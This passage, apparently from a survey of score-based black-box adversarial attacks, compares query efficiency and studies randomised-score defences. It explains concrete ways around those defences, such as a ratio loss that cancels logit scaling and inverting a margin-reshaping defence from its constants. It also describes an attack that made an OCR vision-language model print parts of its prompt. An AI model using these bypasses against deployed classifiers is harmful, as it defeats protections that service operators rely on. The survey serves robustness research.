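Square Attack leads in every row, but only narrowly on VGG-16 at the smaller ε. Its mean of 74 queries on ResNet-50 is almost the same as the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured. The order of the other two attacks depends on ε, since the bandit attack overtakes SignHunter on all three networks when ε doubles. Compared with Andriushchenko and colleagues' test, SignHunter's mean on ResNet-50 is 2.4 times as high and the bandit attack's is about 40% lower. These differences between implementations are too large to allow a firm ranking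 of the two.

Square Attack's lead is less secure under ℓ2. On ResNet-50, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that Square Attack failed on 1.5% of images with a mean of 1,264 queries, while the bandit attack failed on 0.5% with a mean of 2,308. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found failure rates of 0.7% for Square Attack and 6.8% for the bandit attack. On a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the bandit attack had both fewer failures and fewer queries. These ℓ2 runs reused the ℓ∞ settings, which may have hurt both attacks. The benchmark has a related problem because it runs most attacks under both norms, including some designed for only one.

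The advantage of surrogates also depends on the perturbation limit ε. Zheng and colleagues write that the four best surrogate attacks beat the others at any limit, but at 1/255 their best success rate was 31%, which Square Attack matched, and the parsimonious attack reached 27%. At 32/255, every attack succeeded on all images except NES, which succeeded on 79%. Success rates therefore distinguish most of the attacks only at intermediate limits, and at large limits most differ only in query counts.

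The loss function can matter as much as the choice of attack, as it did in the earlier tests of RIBA and of Bhagoji and colleagues' iterative attack. A benchmark that follows each paper's recommended settings also uses that paper's loss function.

### Transformers and robust models

The benchmark's ImageNet targets include ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. Zheng and colleagues measured how hard each network is to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, this ratio was highest on ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt and lowest on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was about as hard to attack as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt for some attacks, including the bandit and parsimonious attacks.

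This ratio can rank networks in the wrong order because the mean leaves out failed attacks. Suppose an attack fools one network on half of the images with a mean of 300 queries, and another on all images with a mean of 1,000. The ratios are 600 and 1,000, so the second network looks harder to attack. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means are 5,150 and 1,000, and the first network looks harder to attack.

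Success rates at a fixed query budget give clearer evidence. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack at ε = 0.05 with 2,500 queries on images that each network classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.6% on a WideResNet and 3.1% on RegNet-Y, both convolutional, but only to 15.1% on MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with transformer attention layers. The difference is smaller in the RIBA experiments, where Square Attack had similar means on ViT-B/16 and Inception v3, although its median was higher on ViT-B/16.

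Newer architectures seem to make score-based attacks take more queries without making the network robust. When Zheng and colleagues attacked twelve networks using each network's own gradients, the transformers and modern convolutional networks withstood the attack no better than the older ResNets. They attribute the higher query counts to smoother decision boundaries, but their evidence is plots around three images.

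Adversarial training sharply reduced the success rates of targeted ℓ∞ attacks on two ResNets, but the attacks that succeeded used about as many queries as on the undefended network. This would be expected if only the images nearest the decision boundary remained vulnerable. MCG lost only 10 to 15% of its success rate across the defences in this test, which is more evidence that a surrogate can make up for a weak signal from the target.

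### Noise in a gradient estimate

Suppose a service adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to the loss an attacker computes from each query. A two-sided difference along u then contains the error

(n₁ − n₂) / 2μ

where n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2·s, so the error in the measured slope has a standard deviation of

√2·s / 2μ = s / (√2·μ)

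A one-sided difference has twice the error of a two-sided one. With s = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the two-sided error is 7.1. If the gradient has length 1, the slope along a Gaussian direction is typically about 1, so the error is about seven times as large as the slope.

Noise in the slopes adds random vectors to the averaged estimate. When q is much smaller than d, reaching the same cosine with the true gradient takes

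1 + s² / (2μ²‖g‖²)

times as many directions. In the example, this factor is 51. Raising μ to 0.01 cuts it to 1.5, at the price of a more blurred loss. Noise therefore moves the best probe size upward, in the trade-off between rounding and curvature described earlier.

Some services add noise to the image instead of the scores. If each pixel value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν, the loss changes, to first order, by a random amount with standard deviation ν‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. The signal and the noise are then both proportional to ‖g‖, so it cancels and leaves a factor of 1 + ν²/(2μ²).

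Rounding causes a different kind of error. The classifier always returns the same score for the same image, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help. A probe that is too small usually measures a slope of zero, but if the loss is next to a rounding threshold, it can measure a slope several times too large. Increasing the probe size μ reduces both errors until the error from the loss's curvature outweighs them.

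### Noise in random search

Random search compares two losses and doesn't divide by μ, so its reliability depends on how much a proposal changes the loss relative to the noise level s. If the attacker queries both images afresh, a proposal that truly raises the loss by Δ still appears to lower it with probability Φ(−Δ/(√2·s)). This probability is 2% for Δ = 3s, 24% for Δ = s, and 47% for Δ = s/10. Proposals that change the loss by much less than s are therefore accepted or rejected almost at random.

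Square Attack and SimBA store the current image's loss when they accept it and don't query that image again. They are more likely to accept an image when noise lowers its measured loss, so they accept some harmful steps early on, and the stored loss tends to be too low. This later makes them reject useful steps. After 100 proposals that leave the true loss unchanged, the stored loss is typically about 2.5s too low, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. A proposal that lowers the true loss by s then has only a 7% chance of acceptance.

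An attacker can repeat each query k times and average the scores. This divides the noise by √k, but the query budget then covers only 1/k as many proposals. Querying the current image again for every comparison removes the bias in the stored loss but doubles the number of queries per comparison.

Noise matters less for attacks that take larger steps. Square Attack's median on ResNet-50 is 11 queries, so the loss falls by about 0.08 per query on a typical image with a starting margin of 0.9. Noise of 0.01 would hardly affect such steps. SimBA-DCT needed 582 queries on average on the same kind of network, or about 400 accepted steps, so each accepted step lowers the true class's probability by roughly 0.002. With noise of 0.01 and fresh readings, SimBA would accept a helpful step of that size 56% of the time and a harmful one 44% of the time. By this calculation, SimBA should be among the attacks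 most sensitive to noise, though *Random Logit Scaling* did not include it in the tests below.

### How the attacks degrade

*Random Logit Scaling* tests four defences, all proposed since 2021, that randomise a model's answers. One adds Gaussian noise to the input image, one adds noise to the logits, and one adds noise to the features inside the network. The newest multiplies all the logits by a random number m, drawn afresh for each query. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with 10,000 queries per image.

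| Condition | NES | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Logit noise | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Feature noise | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Logits × m, m from 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
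| Logits × m, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

NES is the slowest of these attacks when scores are exact, needing a mean of 1,406 queries against Square Attack's 74, but it degrades the least under input noise. It averages 60 samples per step, whereas the other three act on one or two queries at a time. Its mean query count rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 at ν = 0.01 on this network and on three CIFAR-10 networks. The formula 1 + ν²/(2μ²) gives 1.5 for μ = 0.01, so the NES attack probably used a probe size close to that. With the original μ of 0.001, the same noise would have multiplied the number of queries needed by about 51 and exhausted the budget on most images.

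SignHunter is the most fragile overall. It tests each block of signs once per pass, so a wrong decision about a large block remains while the attack tests all the smaller ones. A single score reading that is too low also makes every later sign flip look like a failure.

The bandit attack's success rate hardly changed when the input noise doubled, and it rose on all three CIFAR-10 networks, for example from 46.6% to 54.9% on ResNet-18. Stronger noise may help the attack by sometimes changing the label on its own, since noise of ν = 0.02 also lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Success rates under input noise therefore partly reflect the effect of the noise itself.

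Random scaling never changes the top label, but when m is large it hides nearly all the information in the probabilities. The invented cat classifier from the first section, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, has a probability margin of 0.45, which becomes 0.22 for m = 0.5 and 0.9999 for m = 10. If m ranges up to 1,000, fewer than 1% of queries use a value below 10, so most replies show near-certainty whatever the image. Square Attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 48.5% of images in this setting, with a mean of only 14 queries. Most of these successes probably came from the stripes and first few squares, which often fool a network without any feedback.

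### Attacks adapted to altered scores

An attacker who expects randomized scores can query the same input several times and average the results. *Random Logit Scaling* tests this with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using k queries per proposal. Runs with k up to 10 stopped after 1,000 proposals, and the runs with small and large k used different sets of images.

| Condition | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
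|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Logits × m, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logits × m, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Against input noise, 25 repeats recover almost the full success rate, but the mean number of queries rises about elevenfold, from 115 to 1,264. The noise thus protects few images. With 100 repeats, the success rate drops again, probably because too few proposals fit into the query budget.

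Random scaling holds up best in this table, but averaging is a poor way to attack it. The paper assumes that the attacker can read the scaled logits, and the random factor cancels in any ratio of logit differences. Croce and Hein's rescaled margin loss is such a ratio. For the cat picture it is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 for every m. An attacker using this loss would get the same value each time they queried the same image, as if there were no defence. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can compute the same ratio from their logarithms, unless the small ones have been rounded to zero. The published tests don't include this attack, so they overstate the protection against an informed attacker.

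Other services might reshape the scores deterministically. AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), a 2022 defence, divides the margin into intervals of length τ and reverses its slope within each. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 is returned as 1 and a margin of 4 as 2, so an attacker who makes progress sees the loss rise. Attackers can respond by accepting proposals that raise the loss. A second version of AAA replaces the straight segments with a sine-like curve that rises in some places and falls in others.

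Two 2026 papers broke the sine version by reversing the search direction after a fixed number of failed proposals. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this raised Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4% and the mean number of queries from 115 to 2,946. Fu and colleagues tested reversal alongside two rules that sometimes accept a worse image. One rule does so with a fixed probability, and the other, simulated annealing, with a probability that shrinks over time. The table shows the accuracy of an ImageNet WideResNet after 2,500 queries, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

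| Acceptance rule | Exact scores | Input noise, ν = 0.01 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Fixed chance of a worse image | 36.4% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reversing direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

The last column shows the defence that Fu and colleagues propose. It also divides the margin into intervals of length τ = 6, but within each interval the returned margin jumps between a rising branch and a falling branch. A true margin of 5 is returned as 0.3, 4.9 as 5.23 and 4.5 as 0.45. An attacker who has accepted the image with margin 5 sees most real improvements as setbacks, and reversing the direction doesn't help.

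Fu and colleagues treat 60.9%, the lowest number in the last column, as the defence's worst case. It comes from simulated annealing, which left 58.1% accuracy even on the undefended network, where the standard rule left 1.6%. The result of such a weak attack is weak evidence of how much protection the defence gives. They also prove that the standard attack almost always fails against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that every step changes the scores only slightly and that the starting margin is at least τ. In the experiment, the standard rule fooled the WideResNet protected by that version on about 30% of images, so the assumptions don't describe Square Attack well.

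An attacker who knows the defence's two constants can undo it. Within its interval, a returned margin lies above 1.8 on the rising branch and below 1.8 on the falling branch, so the attacker can tell which branch to invert. From 5.23 the attacker computes (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9, and from 0.45 computes (1.8 − 0.45)/0.3 = 4.5. This recovers the true margin exactly, apart from rounding and boundary cases, and the search can continue as if the scores were unchanged. None of the four acceptance rules uses this inversion, and an attacker who doesn't know the constants would have to estimate them first.

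Javeri and colleagues' defence changes the returned probabilities, within a set limit, so that the gradient estimated from them points away from the true one. They argue that averaging can't undo this change because it is deterministic. Their theorem for gradient-estimation attacks gives an upper bound on the remaining gradient length, and the defence makes that bound larger. A larger upper bound allows for slower progress by the attack but doesn't prove it. Fu and colleagues point out the same weakness in the theory behind input noise.

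### Targets that return text

Zeroth-order attacks need a number to minimise, but the classifier doesn't have to supply it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that reads a picture of a document and writes out its text. The attacker sees only that text and computes the loss by comparing it with the text the model produced for the clean page:

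ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here M is the number of characters in matching blocks, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two strings. If a model reads "total 100" as "total 700", 8 of the 9 characters match, so ρ = 16/18 ≈ 0.89. An untargeted attack lowers ρ, while a targeted attack raises the similarity to a text chosen in advance.

The rest of the attack combines two-sided Gaussian differences, Adam and clipping to the ℓ∞ box, and uses 2q + 1 queries per step. Sun and colleagues stress that this number doesn't depend on the size of the image. But the gradient estimate gets less accurate as images get larger, because its cosine with the true gradient is still about √(q/d) at best, and a document page has many pixels.

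The loss is also much coarser than a rounded probability. It stays constant until some character of the output changes, so small probes usually produce two identical strings and a slope of zero. The model's input pipeline makes this problem worse by rounding pixel values to 8 bits and compressing the page as a JPEG file. Sun and colleagues therefore use a probe large enough to survive compression.

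The pilot results are weak. Some demonstration pages made the model repeat itself, stop early or print parts of its prompt. But none of the nine untargeted runs completed in the formal pilot lowered ρ to the success threshold of 0.05, and the attack did not achieve controlled targeted rewriting. Meeting that threshold requires almost no text in common with the original transcription, so the runs may have caused damage that the success rate doesn't reflect.

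Square Attack, a random search method, only needs to know which of two images is closer to success. An attacker could in principle ask a vision-language model to compare the images and use its answer in place of two scores. Wrong answers would act like noise, and would probably be most common for small steps, where the two images hardly differ.
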